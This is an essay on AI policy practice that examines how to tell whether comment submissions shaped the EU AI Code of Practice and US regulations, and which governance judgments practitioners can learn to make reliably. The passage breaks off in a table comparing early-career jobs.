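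Shared wording can mislead even more. The submission proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment when three conditions hold: the model poses additional risks compared with existing ones, the company lacks the expertise to assess them, and it can find qualified assessors. The final text contains conditions similar to the first and third. All three ideas were already in the second draft, three months before the submission, so the commenter probably took the wording from the drafters. Someone who compared only the submission and the final text might conclude that the chairs had borrowed from the submission.

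The submission also changed how the conditions combine. The second draft required outside assessors if there was additional risk or the company lacked expertise. The submission would only encourage their use, and only if both conditions held. Replacing "or" with "and" would barely change a measure of text overlap, but it means that a company with a large expert team would not need outside assessors even for a dangerous new model.

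So a useful comparison needs at least four documents: the draft that people commented on, the submission, the next draft and the final text. Searching other submissions and earlier official documents for the same phrase also helps. Even then, the comparison misses whatever happened before the first draft. Any of the first 427 submissions could have shaped the Code more than all the later ones did, but there was no earlier text to compare with the first draft.

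### What a written reply reveals

In the second draft, the chairs added notes explaining what they had changed and why. These notes are often more informative than the changes.

According to the note on outside assessment, some commenters wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft, and others wanted none. AI companies objected that there were still few qualified assessors, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that companies could end up needing approval before releasing a model. In response, the chairs specified when outside assessment was needed. They also clarified that the results were due only when the model went on the market, and that companies could disagree with the assessors' recommendations.

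An advocate of mandatory testing could learn from this that the companies' strongest worry was apparently about who decides on a release, so wording that left the decision with the company might meet less resistance. The advocate could also see that repeating that testing matters would add little, because the chairs had already heard it from many people.

The note also shows a legal limit. The chairs wrote that their approach followed their interpretation of Recital 114, a passage in the AI Act's introduction. The submission on the third draft relied on the same recital to argue that companies may choose between internal and external testing. The legal question was therefore still in dispute, and a commenter could contribute more with a good argument about Recital 114 than with another general case for testing.

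A reply sometimes reveals what drafters believe about the world. Companies had complained that they would have to estimate the computing power for a training run in advance. The chairs answered that training runs cost so much that companies were unlikely to start one without a reasonable estimate. A commenter who disagreed could then challenge that belief with evidence about how companies plan training runs.

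Other parts of a reply carry almost no information. The chairs called the feedback "extremely helpful" in their opening statement to the second draft and again in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but this praise went to everyone, like a staffer's thanks at the end of a meeting.

### American agencies write for judges too

In the United States, federal agencies must legally respond to substantive comments before they finalize a rule. Companies and trade groups often sue over new rules, commonly arguing that the agency ignored important comments. *Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Courts threw out its rules on shareholder nominations to company boards in 2011, share buybacks in 2023 and private fund advisers in 2024.

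An agency that expects a lawsuit writes its replies partly for a judge. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies replied in much more detail to comments about a rule's legal basis than to other comments, but the legal comments rarely led them to change the policy. An agency that writes three pages in reply to a legal objection probably took it seriously as a legal threat, rather than as a reason to revise the rule. Comments that only asked for clearer language led to changes more than half the time, significantly more often than substantive requests did.

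The SEC's explanations are unusually useful because its staff cite particular letters, usually in footnotes, when they discuss a change. Few public records make it easier to link a change to a comment. But a citation doesn't prove that the letter caused the change. An agency that already wants to make a change has reason to cite every letter that supports it, since a judge may later ask what the change was based on. An agency may also discuss a letter at length only to reject it, so it helps to check whether the agency made a change after citing the letter, and in which direction.

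A program may now read the comments people send to agencies. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether a comment supports, opposes or is neutral toward a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. If officials saw only the sorted results, they could miss a carefully drafted alternative paragraph because it had been recorded only as opposition. Former officials warn that courts may overturn decisions made this way, which could push agencies to keep people reading the comments.

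### Four questions about a changed draft

When a new draft contains something like what an organisation asked for, its staff tend to feel they succeeded. They are treating four questions as one, though each needs different evidence.

1. Did the drafters read the submission? A reply that deals with its particular argument is good evidence. General thanks are not.
2. Did the words come from us? An unusual phrase that appears in no earlier draft and in nobody else's submission is good evidence. A phrase that everyone in the field uses is worth very little.
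3. Would an equivalent provision have appeared anyway? The text alone can't settle this. It depends on who else was asking, what the law required and what the drafters already wanted.
4. Is the provision good? Nothing about its origin bears on this.

Public statements about the Code show how people shift from one of these questions to another. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, welcomed outside evaluations and was pleased that the drafters had taken feedback on earlier versions "on board". This is a careful claim, since it concerns feedback in general and answers only the first question. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, went further. Benifei told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that parliamentarians had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and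 that AI companies had won important concessions. Both claims may well be true, but saying that someone secured a provision answers the third question, which requires knowing what the chairs would have written if the parliamentarians had said nothing.

The fourth question is the easiest to forget, because by the time a provision appears, its supporters have usually spent months arguing for it. Regardless of whose wording the chairs used, outside testing will reduce risk only if the evaluators find problems that the company missed and the company then acts on them. If qualified evaluators remain scarce, companies may use the second exception so often that the requirement has little effect.

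### How much one phrase proves

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far apart the answers can be. An organisation submits a paragraph containing an unusual phrase. Before the next draft comes out, there is a 30 percent chance that the drafters will use the submission. If they do, the phrase appears in that draft 40 percent of the time, because drafters often take an idea and reword it. If they don't, the phrase appears 2 percent of the time, by coincidence or through someone else.

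Out of 1,000 such submissions, the drafters use 300, and the phrase appears in 120 of those cases. It also appears in 14 of the 700 cases where they do not use the submission. So when the phrase appears, the chance that the drafters used the submission is 120 out of 134, or about 90 percent.

The organisation can now be about 90 percent sure that drafters took the words from its submission. But suppose that when drafters use a submission, there is only a 30 percent chance that the draft would otherwise have lacked an equivalent provision. The chance that the submission made the difference is then 0.9 × 0.3, or about 27 percent. If there is also a 70 percent chance that the provision is good, the organisation has about a 19 percent chance of having added a good provision that would otherwise have been missing, and about an 8 percent chance of having added a bad one.

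These results depend heavily on two of the inputs.

| Assumptions | Chance that the drafters used the submission | Chance that it made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 27% |
| The phrase appears 20% of the time without the submission | 46% | 14% |
| The chance of use beforehand is 10%, not 30% | 69% | 21% |

The second row describes a phrase that is already in use. If the organisation took it from an earlier official document, the drafters could have taken it from there too, so the match is much weaker evidence that they used the organisation's submission. "Bug bounty", the practice of paying outsiders who find flaws, is a real example. It appears in the second draft of the Code, in the submission on the third draft, and in an earlier submission, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. Its appearance in a later text would therefore not show any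 of the commenters that their submission had an effect.

The absence of a phrase is also weak evidence. In the original example, the phrase is missing in 180 of the 300 cases where the drafters used the submission and in 686 of the 700 where they did not, so its absence lowers the chance of use only from 30 percent to about 21 percent. An organisation that finds none of its own sentences in a new draft can't conclude that the drafters ignored its submission.

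The 30 percent chance that the provision would otherwise have been missing is the most doubtful figure, because nobody observes it. Drafters are also most likely to borrow a paragraph when they have already decided to include a provision on the subject, in which case the submission supplies only the wording. So the submissions whose words drafters adopt may be the ones that changed the rule's requirements least.

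### Do comments change rules?

Research on American rules can help estimate the other input, the chance that drafters will use a submission at all. Rules change a great deal between proposal and final text. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey compared the obligations in 954 pairs of proposed and final rules from 2016 to 2026. Only 32 percent of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. Agencies dropped about 13,700, modified about 2,050, and added roughly 6,700 that had no counterpart in the proposal.

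Some of the missing obligations probably survived in new wording that the matching method could not recognise. Still, proposed obligations usually disappear, whether or not the person who finds one gone had asked the agency to delete it. The share that survived varied by agency, with 57 percent surviving at the Treasury and only 19 percent at the Interior Department. The comparison does not show how many of these changes were due to comments, since agencies also make changes for their own reasons.

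Other studies compare what commenters wanted with what agencies did. Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

Du and colleagues reached a similar result with a more direct method. They took 25 SEC rules on corporate governance and the more than 6,600 letters sent about them, and used the SEC's citations to link letters to specific changes. On average, a letter from a listed company led to about 0.35 more changes in the direction it requested than a letter from an academic did, after subtracting changes in the opposite direction. The SEC also cited company letters 69 percent more often. Differences in the letters' length or sophistication do not explain the gap. Du and colleagues suspect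 that the SEC pays attention to who is writing, and especially to who could afford to sue.

Pritchard, Guseva and colleagues (2025), in *SEC Rulemaking*, found that academics' comments had no statistically significant effect at any stage. The people who appeared influential had also lobbied the SEC in person. This fits a caution from Du and colleagues, who treat the letter as the visible part of a larger effort that may include private meetings and political connections. A change credited to a letter may therefore have come from private contact.

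All of these studies have trouble establishing causes. Costa and Desmarais point out in *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* that many people often ask for the same change, so it is hard to tell whose request mattered. This was also a problem with the Code. Industry bodies attacked the third draft's "burdensome" outside risk assessments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and the submission from the lobby register contained the same complaint. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, suggests that whether groups mobilise the public may also depend on how likely they think they are to win, which would distort any comparison between issues with and without campaigns.

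Most AI governance organisations resemble the academics in these studies more than they resemble listed companies, since they rarely have the money or the legal standing to sue. On this evidence, 30 percent is too high an estimate of the chance that drafters at an American agency will use a small non-profit's submission, and the last row of the table may be closer. The chairs of the Code may have been more open than an agency to a good paragraph from a stranger, because they were independent experts writing a voluntary text and had asked for help with specific questions, but nobody seems to have measured this.

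Du and colleagues also found that 96 percent of the letters from listed companies favoured managers, by asking for less oversight or more discretion. When the SEC made such a change and cited a company's letter in discussing it, that company's shares did about 0.7 percent worse than the market over the three days around the final rule. Shares of companies whose letters had not succeeded in this way did about 0.7 percent better. Shareholders apparently thought the changes their managers had won were bad for them. Share prices reflect only investors' interests, but AI policy has no measure as quick for whether a successful edit did harm.

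### CeSIA and the Hiroshima questions

The French centre CeSIA puts much of its effort into official wording. Outsiders never see about 70 percent of its work, which includes private memos for a single policymaker. One of its projects concerned the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries started and the OECD's secretariat oversees. The framework is a list of questions that AI companies answer publicly.

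CeSIA's co-founder Charbel describes making sure the list included a question on whistleblower protection. Another added question is about the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become unreasonable unless the company reduced them. One of Charbel's main measures of success is how often official documents that will change AI policy cite CeSIA's recommendations.

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show that an organisation has adapted to their views without changing them. Alfour is challenging the 30 percent in the example above, because the more acceptable a proposal already is, the more likely someone else would have supplied it.

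Some details of Charbel's own account support the objection. Charbel often advises officials that they can back a measure without political risk because another official document already uses the same framing. The advice is sensible, but an organisation that gives it will see a lot of familiar language in later documents. The threshold question also closely resembles a commitment that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Whistleblower protection appears in both the first draft of the EU Code and California's SB 53, so CeSIA was not alone in wanting it.

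Charbel concedes that what officials now accept may not be enough, and offers only a partial reply to this objection. Officials would accept some measures that are missing because nobody has thought to propose them, and campaigners who hold out for a moratorium can overlook modest requests, such as incident reporting, that have a real chance of passing. Charbel also hopes that modest safeguards will produce evidence of danger that makes stronger measures possible.

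The point about missing measures is the best of these. Officials may be willing to ask companies about whistleblowers but never get round to it, in which case whoever drafts the question has made a difference. Alfour's objection therefore lowers the value of a citation but doesn't eliminate it. To judge a particular case, one would need to know how long the gap had been there, who else had noticed it, and whether officials had another text available, none of which a citation count shows.

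A commenter who works in French AI policy raised a separate doubt about whether CeSIA's work had caused some of the larger outcomes Charbel had listed. Charbel responded by adding that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority of the rooms involved, and by limiting its concrete claims to results that outsiders can check now or will soon be able to, including the Hiroshima amendments. That standard is honest, but it only lets outsiders check whether the questions are there and perhaps who wrote them, not whether the OECD would have added similar ones anyway or whether companies behave any better because they have to answer them.

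### Counting edits

Some advocates suggest that funders judge policy organisations partly by the number and importance of the edits they get into bills, regulations or executive orders. An accepted edit is much stronger evidence of influence than a meeting, because an office has to decide something before it changes a text. The texts are also often public, which makes the claim hard to invent.

But accepted edits are rare. The Center for AI Policy got three into draft bills in two years, which is too few to tell skill from luck. An organisation can also easily raise its count by asking for changes that agencies like to grant, such as clearer definitions. If Leahey's figures are a guide, many edits to a proposed rule will disappear when the obligation they improved is dropped, so it makes sense to count again when the final text appears.

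Weighting each edit by its importance helps, as long as the weight also reflects the chance that the edit made a difference. Suppose one organisation gets ten clarifications accepted, each worth 1 unit with a 5 percent chance of having made the difference. Another gets a single provision accepted, worth 20 units, with the 27 percent chance from the example. The first organisation has ten times as many accepted edits, but its expected contribution is 0.5 units, compared with 5.4 for the second. The weights are guesses, and the organisation's own staff are the wrong people to make them.

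Counting accepted edits, however they are weighted, doesn't measure an organisation's influence when its job is to keep something in a text. Industry groups spent the spring of 2025 trying to make outside evaluation optional in the EU Code, but it stayed mandatory for companies that sign. If an advocacy group's arguments persuaded the chairs to keep the requirement, that may have mattered more than a dozen accepted amendments, yet it would add nothing to the group's edit count.

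## Which governance judgments can become reliable intuition

Reactions and drafts give a practitioner plenty of practice, but only at some of the judgments the job requires. The table below applies the five audit questions to seven common governance judgments and pairs each with one that an ML researcher makes. The waits and case counts are rough estimates for someone who works on policy full time and goes back to check what happened.

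| Governance judgment | Wait for an answer | Cases a year | Noise | Traceable to the judgment? | Do past cases resemble future ones? | Verdict on intuition | ML counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this staffer raise the matter with the member? | Days to weeks | 50 to 100 | Moderate | Yes, by asking | While the staff stay | Can become reliable | Will this change raise the score? |
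| Which objection will this agency make? | Months | 5 to 20 | Low | Yes, in writing | While the law and the leadership stay | Can become reliable | Which flaw will reviewers point out? |
| Will this wording survive the next draft? | Weeks to months | 10 to 30 | Moderate | Yes, though not the reason | Within one drafting process | Partly | Will this gain hold on a second dataset? |
| Will this bill leave committee? | Months | 10 to 40 | Moderate | Yes | Until the chair changes | Partly | Should we drop this direction? |
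| Will this law change company conduct? | Years | Fewer than 1 | High | Rarely | Poorly | Reason it out and check | Will other developers adopt this method? |
| Will it lower the chance of catastrophe? | Perhaps never | None | Extreme | No | Nobody knows | Reason it out and check | Will this safety method work on far more capable models? |
| Will it backfire? | Weeks for a quick backlash, years for other harm | A few quick ones | High | Sometimes | Poorly | Partly for a quick backlash, otherwise reason it out | Will training against a behaviour only hide it? |

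### Why the verdicts differ

Predicting what a staffer will do after a briefing is the governance judgment closest to running an experiment. A practitioner who briefs eight offices a month gets about 100 cases a year and can phone each staffer two weeks later to ask what they did. But practitioners can distort the results, because they tend to send better material to the offices they expect to be keen and to follow up with them more persistently. The extra effort makes those offices more likely to act, so the predictions look more accurate than they were.

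An agency's objections come up less often, but the answers are unusually clear because many agencies reply to comments in writing. A practitioner can also learn from other people's cases by reading an old proposal and a comment on it, guessing the agency's reply, and then looking it up. This only teaches them to predict what the agency will write. American agencies write partly for judges, so a practitioner can become very good at predicting the stated reason while remaining unsure of the real one.

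Predicting which wording will survive is harder to learn than the number of cases suggests. A practitioner may follow thirty clauses through one draft, but the same few drafters decide all of them, so the thirty outcomes are far from independent. Outcomes can also reverse. The duty to report near-misses was removed from the EU's Code of Practice in one draft and restored in the next. A practitioner's hit rate also needs to be compared with that of a simple rule. Only about a third of the obligations in proposed American rules survive to the final text, so someone who always predicted removal would be right about two times in three.

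Most bills in the US Congress die in committee, and it is hard to predict such a lopsided outcome better than a simple rule does. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared people's predictions with those of a formula. The formula did better in 63 studies and about as well in 65, and people did better in only 8. Formulas do better in noisy settings mainly because they apply weak cues more consistently than people do. Kahneman and Klein suggest using a formula to predict which borrowers will default, where defaults are rare and the useful facts are easy to record.

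Practitioners' intuition about committee votes can become partly reliable. Anyone can record whether the chair supports a bill, whether it has sponsors from both parties and how similar bills fared in the past. A practitioner's hunch is most useful for what the record misses, such as a private promise from the chair to the sponsor. It therefore makes sense to start with a forecast based on the record and use intuition to adjust it slightly.

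Nobody gets much practice at predicting whether a law will change what companies do. An advocate may see three or four relevant laws take effect in a career, and other causes make each law's effect hard to isolate, as with California's SB 53. The advocate can instead reason it out by asking what the law requires, who will check compliance, what a violation costs compared with complying, and how companies responded to similar laws in other industries. They can then test their answers by finding evidence on each point and asking someone who disagrees to attack the weakest.

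Practitioners have even less to learn from when they judge the chance of catastrophe. None of them has watched a series of AI catastrophes happen or fail to happen, so a feeling that a measure "makes us safer" can't come from recognizing a familiar pattern. The feeling may still be right, but its support has to come from an argument about how a disaster could happen and which step the measure would block.

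Someone who warns that a policy "will backfire" may be predicting a quick backlash or a slower harm, and the feedback on these two predictions is very different. A backlash might be an offended committee chair, a hostile headline or a trade association calling legislators' offices. Practitioners see several of these a year and can learn the warning signs. Slower harm, such as a rule entrenching the largest companies or turning AI safety into a partisan cause, takes years to show, and people may never agree on whether it happened. Both fears bring the same uneasy feeling, so someone with a good record of predicting backlash can easily sound authoritative about slower harm.

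Mistakes of caution are also hard to notice, because a practitioner who avoids every move that seems likely to backfire never finds out which would have gone well. If ControlAI had listened to the early advisers who ruled out the word "extinction", their advice would still seem right.

### Forecasting the results of policy trials

If these verdicts are right, people who have seen many results of one kind should predict such results fairly well and do worse on other kinds. Trials of nudges can test this. A nudge is a small change in how an agency presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. It forbids nothing and barely changes the money at stake. Many governments have nudge units that design and test these changes.

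*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) analyses 126 trials, covering more than 23 million people, from the complete trial records of two large American nudge units. The trials randomly assigned people to receive a nudge or not. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency hoped, such as getting a vaccine, by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17 percent. DellaVigna and Linos also asked 237 people to predict that average.

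| Forecasters | Number | Median forecast | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who had run no field experiments | 86 | 5.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 42 | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Nudge-unit staff | 28 | 1.95 points | 1.4 points |

The staff came closest, although as far as DellaVigna and Linos know, neither unit had calculated its average. The staff had apparently learned the average by watching one trial after another.

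The researchers had experience too, but they had learned from a biased sample. In published papers, the average nudge had an effect of 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos, in the 2022 version of their study, attribute about 70 percent of the gap between the papers and the nudge units to selective publication, made worse by small trials. The nudge units kept a record of every trial, including the many that found little. Their staff's median guess for the average effect in published papers was 3.3 points, so they misjudged those results as badly as the researchers had misjudged theirs. For judging a colleague's experience, the fifth audit question is therefore at least as important as the number of years.

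Knowing the average effect did not make people good at predicting which nudges would work best. Each participant also predicted how well three nudges, drawn from a set of 14, had worked. The median forecasts rose somewhat with the actual effects, but not significantly, and the relationship was about as weak among experienced forecasters as among beginners. By the usual formula, the reported statistic implies a correlation of just under 0.4, which with 14 trials could reflect modest skill or none. Similarly, the experts who reviewed ML research ideas knew roughly how well a typical human idea would work, but not which ideas would work well.

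The evidence for the staff's success also comes from only 28 people, who volunteered through email lists and Twitter. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed the forecasts of individual trials and found that always predicting "no effect" would have beaten the forecasters as a group by a wide margin. Bowen grouped people by how many trials they had run rather than by where they worked. Those who had run more than five still overestimated the effects by 2.2 points on average. They did about 1.4 points better than beginners, but the difference was not statistically significant.

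Another study in Bowen's analysis shows that working in a field does not by itself teach people what works. Ninety practitioners from behavioural science companies predicted how much each of 53 nudges would increase visits to a gym. They overestimated the effect of every nudge, predicting an average of 2.5 extra visits a week when the actual average was about one extra visit every six weeks.

Officials who choose programmes may see fewer measured results than nudge-unit staff do. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed about 400 policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at events and offices of two development banks. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects on school enrolment of two hypothetical programmes, cash payments to families and school meals. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were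 surer of them, although they reported knowing less about such programmes.

Vivalt and Coville then showed everyone new results. People shifted their estimates more towards results that were better than they had expected than towards results that were worse. They also gave too little weight to how precise the results were, though the evidence for this is weaker. In a simulation with six new studies, the typical respondent ends up estimating an effect of 4.5 points, with a 95 percent range 2.2 points wide. A correct calculation gives an effect of 4.1 points and a range 3.2 points wide. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between the three groups.

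Since the programmes were hypothetical, nobody can score these beliefs as forecasts. The policymakers' guesses, taken together, resembled the spread of results from real cash-payment studies, so they may not have been too optimistic. Overconfidence is the clearer concern, because each policymaker was surer of a particular answer than the range of real results would justify.

Political forecasting shows a similar divide between short and long horizons. In the long-range study that Kahneman and Klein rely on, Philip Tetlock found that specialists forecast no better than newspaper readers. In later tournaments, where most questions resolved within about a year, he and his colleagues found that some forecasters stayed well ahead of others from one year to the next, and that training and teamwork improved accuracy.

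Practitioners could plausibly become skilled at questions like "Will this bill leave committee by June?", which resemble the tournament questions. The nudge results are more discouraging for judgments about what a law will do. Nudge trials give about the best feedback any policy gets, with random assignment, thousands of people and a result that nobody disputes. Even so, experienced people could not reliably tell which letter would work better. A practitioner with a hunch about which AI law will change companies' conduct has had far less feedback to learn from.

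### How learned patterns expire

A pattern is useful only until it changes. US President Donald Trump's statements on AI in the autumn of 2026 show that this can happen within weeks, even when the same official stays in office.

In late July, after the Hugging Face hack, President Trump said his administration was considering controls on AI (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters "We can put guardrails" but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). His tone hardened almost at once, and *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also claimed to be a sufficient guardrail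 against rogue AI. On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*).

A week later, the heads of AI companies agreed to an accord that included internal and external reviews (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). By early November, he had told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On 19 November, he told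 Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management, but he opposed stringent regulation (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

Suppose an adviser concluded in mid-September that mentioning AI risk to this White House would end the conversation. In early October, the adviser would have stayed away just as the administration was setting up a body to deal with AI. An adviser who concluded in early November that the president was ready for binding rules would have had to reconsider before the end of the month. Someone who met officials once a month would have had one or two cases to learn from between changes in the White House's position.

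Some of Trump's views changed much less. He worried about losing ground to China in July, September and November, and consistently seemed to prefer letting companies police themselves to imposing sweeping rules. Throughout that period, an adviser could have used the worry about China as a cue to present a safety measure as compatible with staying ahead. But the stable views are much easier to identify in hindsight than they were in mid-September, and a president's remarks are only a rough guide to what an administration will do.

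Coalitions shift too. In 2026 OpenAI was lobbying Congress to pass mandatory safety rules, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, although anyone who followed SB 53 a year earlier had good reason to expect the company to oppose such rules. Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. In California, Governor Newsom, who in 2024 had vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits, signed one bill that provides for independent organisations to assess frontier models and another that sets up a register of AI auditors.

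Even a good sense of which bills leave committee can become outdated this way. LaCasse reports that House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, in case they won the chamber in November. A practitioner who had spent ten years learning how the existing committees handle technology bills would have to start again with a new chair and staff, and with rivals on the old committees who might resent losing the subject.

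Changes in the technology can make a familiar objection much weaker. In 2024, eight members of Congress dismissed the worries behind SB 1047 as "hypothetical", and an advocate would have been right to prepare for that objection in every meeting. It became harder to make after AI agents broke into a real company. The people LaCasse cites attribute the Klobuchar bill largely to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction, a subject practitioners had recently been telling each other to avoid.

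Whether a person can learn a pattern depends partly on how many cases they see before it changes. Suppose patterns last two years on average. Someone who briefs eight offices a month then sees about 190 cases per pattern, far more than the 37 needed to recognise a 70 percent hit rate. Someone who tracks 20 bills a year in one committee sees 40, which is barely enough, and the pattern has almost expired by the time they have learned it. Someone who studies how companies respond to AI laws sees one or two. ML researchers' patterns also expire, perhaps faster, since a trick that helped one generation of models may do nothing for the next. But at 200 experiments a year, a researcher can collect 37 new cases in about ten weeks.

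### Craft and policy merit

Policy organisations often have to decide how much to defer to people with a long record of getting measures through a legislature or ministry. Some people think outsiders badly underrate this skill. Others accept that it helps get measures adopted but think it helps little in judging which measures deserve adoption.

One reason to defer to experienced people is that they can be highly skilled without being able to explain how. Neonatal nurses could sense infections but couldn't say what cues they were using. Researchers drew out those cues, nurses at a second hospital confirmed them, and the researchers turned them into a training course for new nurses. An operator who says "not this week" may likewise be responding to a real cue, such as a chief of staff who has stopped copying a colleague into emails.

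Kahneman and Klein also consider it a mark of genuine expertise to notice when a case fits no familiar pattern. An operator's unease would then be worth hearing even in a new situation, because it may be the first sign that the usual approach won't work. Defenders of craft can add that a brilliant proposal does no good if nobody adopts it, and that outsiders who ignore operators tend to repeat mistakes the operators made years ago.

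One argument against trusting the intuition of governance experts is that their reputations may not reflect whether their policies do good. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers who study experts in the field usually identify them by their colleagues' judgment. That works for fire captains, whose colleagues can see how far the fire spread. A policy operator's colleagues see whether the bill passed, but rarely whether it did any good, so a high reputation is evidence of skill at passing bills. Similarly, financial analysts may be good at judging whether a company will do well, but that doesn't tell them whether its shares are underpriced.

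People also answer an easy question in place of a hard one without noticing. In one of Kahneman and Klein's examples, people hear that a student read fluently at age four and guess the student's final university grades. They tend to pick grades about as impressive as the early reading, although the two are only loosely related. Similarly, when colleagues ask an operator "Is this a good policy?", the operator may instead answer "Would this pass?", which someone with thirty years of experience can answer immediately and confidently. Over time, the operator can go from believing that a policy could never pass to believing that it would be a mistake, without any new evidence about the policy.

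Getting a change adopted also doesn't guarantee that it helps the people it is supposed to serve. When listed companies won changes to the SEC's rules, their shareholders seem to have been worse off.

Defenders of craft reasonably reply that the two kinds of knowledge overlap. Someone who spent ten years at an enforcement agency has seen which reporting rules companies obey and which they satisfy with a form letter. Because that person has had feedback on what rules do, their hunch that a clause is unenforceable may deserve trust. But the critics are right about the many operators whose work ends when the bill is signed, because nothing in their experience would have corrected a mistaken view of the law's effects.

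Organisations should not necessarily defer to analysts on merit either. In the nudge study, the staff who ran the trials predicted the average effect better than researchers did, including researchers with plenty of field experience. A policy researcher who has read widely but never seen what became of a recommendation has the same problem judging merit as the operator, and lacks the operator's skill at getting measures adopted. So it seems reasonable to let the operator decide whom to approach, when and in what words, but to make everyone argue for their view of whether the measure is worth having. This is hard when the operator's tactical advice changes the measure itself, for example by dropping the audits to win a vote. Somebody then has to weigh a fairly reliable estimate of the chance of passage against an unreliable estimate of what the audits were worth, and can easily let the first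 decide the matter just because it is more reliable.

### Tasks and careers

A policy practitioner could object that ML researchers are no better off when they decide which safety research to pursue. It is as hard to learn from experience whether a method will control systems far more capable than today's as it is to learn whether a law will prevent a disaster. By this argument, whether people can develop reliable intuition depends much more on the task than on their career.

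The objection is mostly right. In the last three rows of the table, the ML judgments face nearly the same obstacles as the governance ones. Despite thousands of quick experiments on sparse autoencoders, the field went years without knowing whether the technique was worth so much effort. Nudge-unit staff work on policy, yet they get feedback that many researchers would envy. Feedback alone gives no reason to prefer a safety researcher's hunch to a legislative staffer's about whether a measure will lower the chance of catastrophe. The researcher may know more about how AI systems fail, but that knowledge should appear in the researcher's argument.

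The careers still differ in two ways that matter to someone assessing a colleague. A larger share of an ML researcher's ordinary judgments gets a quick and traceable answer, and ML researchers can more easily break a slow question into faster ones. A researcher who doubts that a method would catch a deceptive model can train a small model to deceive, try the method on it and have a result within days. The result wouldn't settle whether the method works on stronger models, but a failure would be informative. A governance practitioner can't test a law in a laboratory. The nearest substitutes are laws in another state or industry, where somebody else chose the details and many other things differ.

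### When someone says a move "feels wrong"

Suppose an organisation plans to criticise an AI company in public a week before a hearing, and an experienced colleague says that it feels wrong. The feeling may reflect something the colleague has learned, so dismissing it could waste that knowledge, but some hunches are unreliable. These questions help to judge whether to trust this one.

1. What do you expect to happen, to whom, and by when? "The chair's staff will stop returning our calls this month" is a prediction that experience could support. "It will poison the debate" needs more work before anyone can judge it.
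2. Do you think the move will fail, or that it would be bad if it succeeded? The colleague may have a long record on the first and none on the second.
3. When have you seen this before, and how did you find out how it ended? Six cases in which the colleague later spoke to the offices involved are worth more than thirty remembered impressions.
4. Were you ever wrong about this, or did you always avoid the move? Someone who has never seen it tried can't know how often it works.
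5. Who was in charge in those cases, and what has changed since? If the lesson comes from a chair who has retired, or from before the Hugging Face hack, it may have expired.
6. What did you notice this time? A vague answer doesn't discredit the hunch, and going through one past incident in detail may bring out the cues.
7. Imagine that we went ahead and it was a disaster. What happened? Klein uses this exercise, which he calls a premortem, with whole project teams, because people think of more reasons for a failure once they assume that it has occurred.
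8. What would we see in the next two weeks if you were wrong? If the colleague can name something, such as a friendly call from the chair's office after a draft goes round privately, the organisation can look for it before it publishes. If nothing could show it within two years, the colleague should set out the argument, and the others should judge it as they would a newcomer's.

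## Arranging governance work so that it teaches more

When practitioners can't say how similar past cases ended, the reason is often their job rather than any failing of their own. They can't make a law's effects appear sooner, but they can choose jobs, mentors and habits that give them more feedback.

### Jobs that show how things end

One way to compare early jobs is to count the complete cycles each offers. A cycle is complete when a person makes a judgment and is still there to see what happened. The numbers below are guesses for a junior person.

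| Role | A cycle that usually finishes | Cycles a year | What the role rarely shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative office | Preparing a hearing or a markup and watching it | 30 to 60 | What a law does after it passes |
| Agency | Predicting how companies will respond to a rule, a request or an inspection | 5 to 20 | Whether a different rule would have worked better |
| Standards body | Commenting on a draft and reading the committee's reply | 20 to 50 comments, on one or two drafts | Whether companies that follow the standard are safer |
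| Think tank | Publishing a report and seeing who uses it | 2 to 4 | Whether anyone acted because of it |

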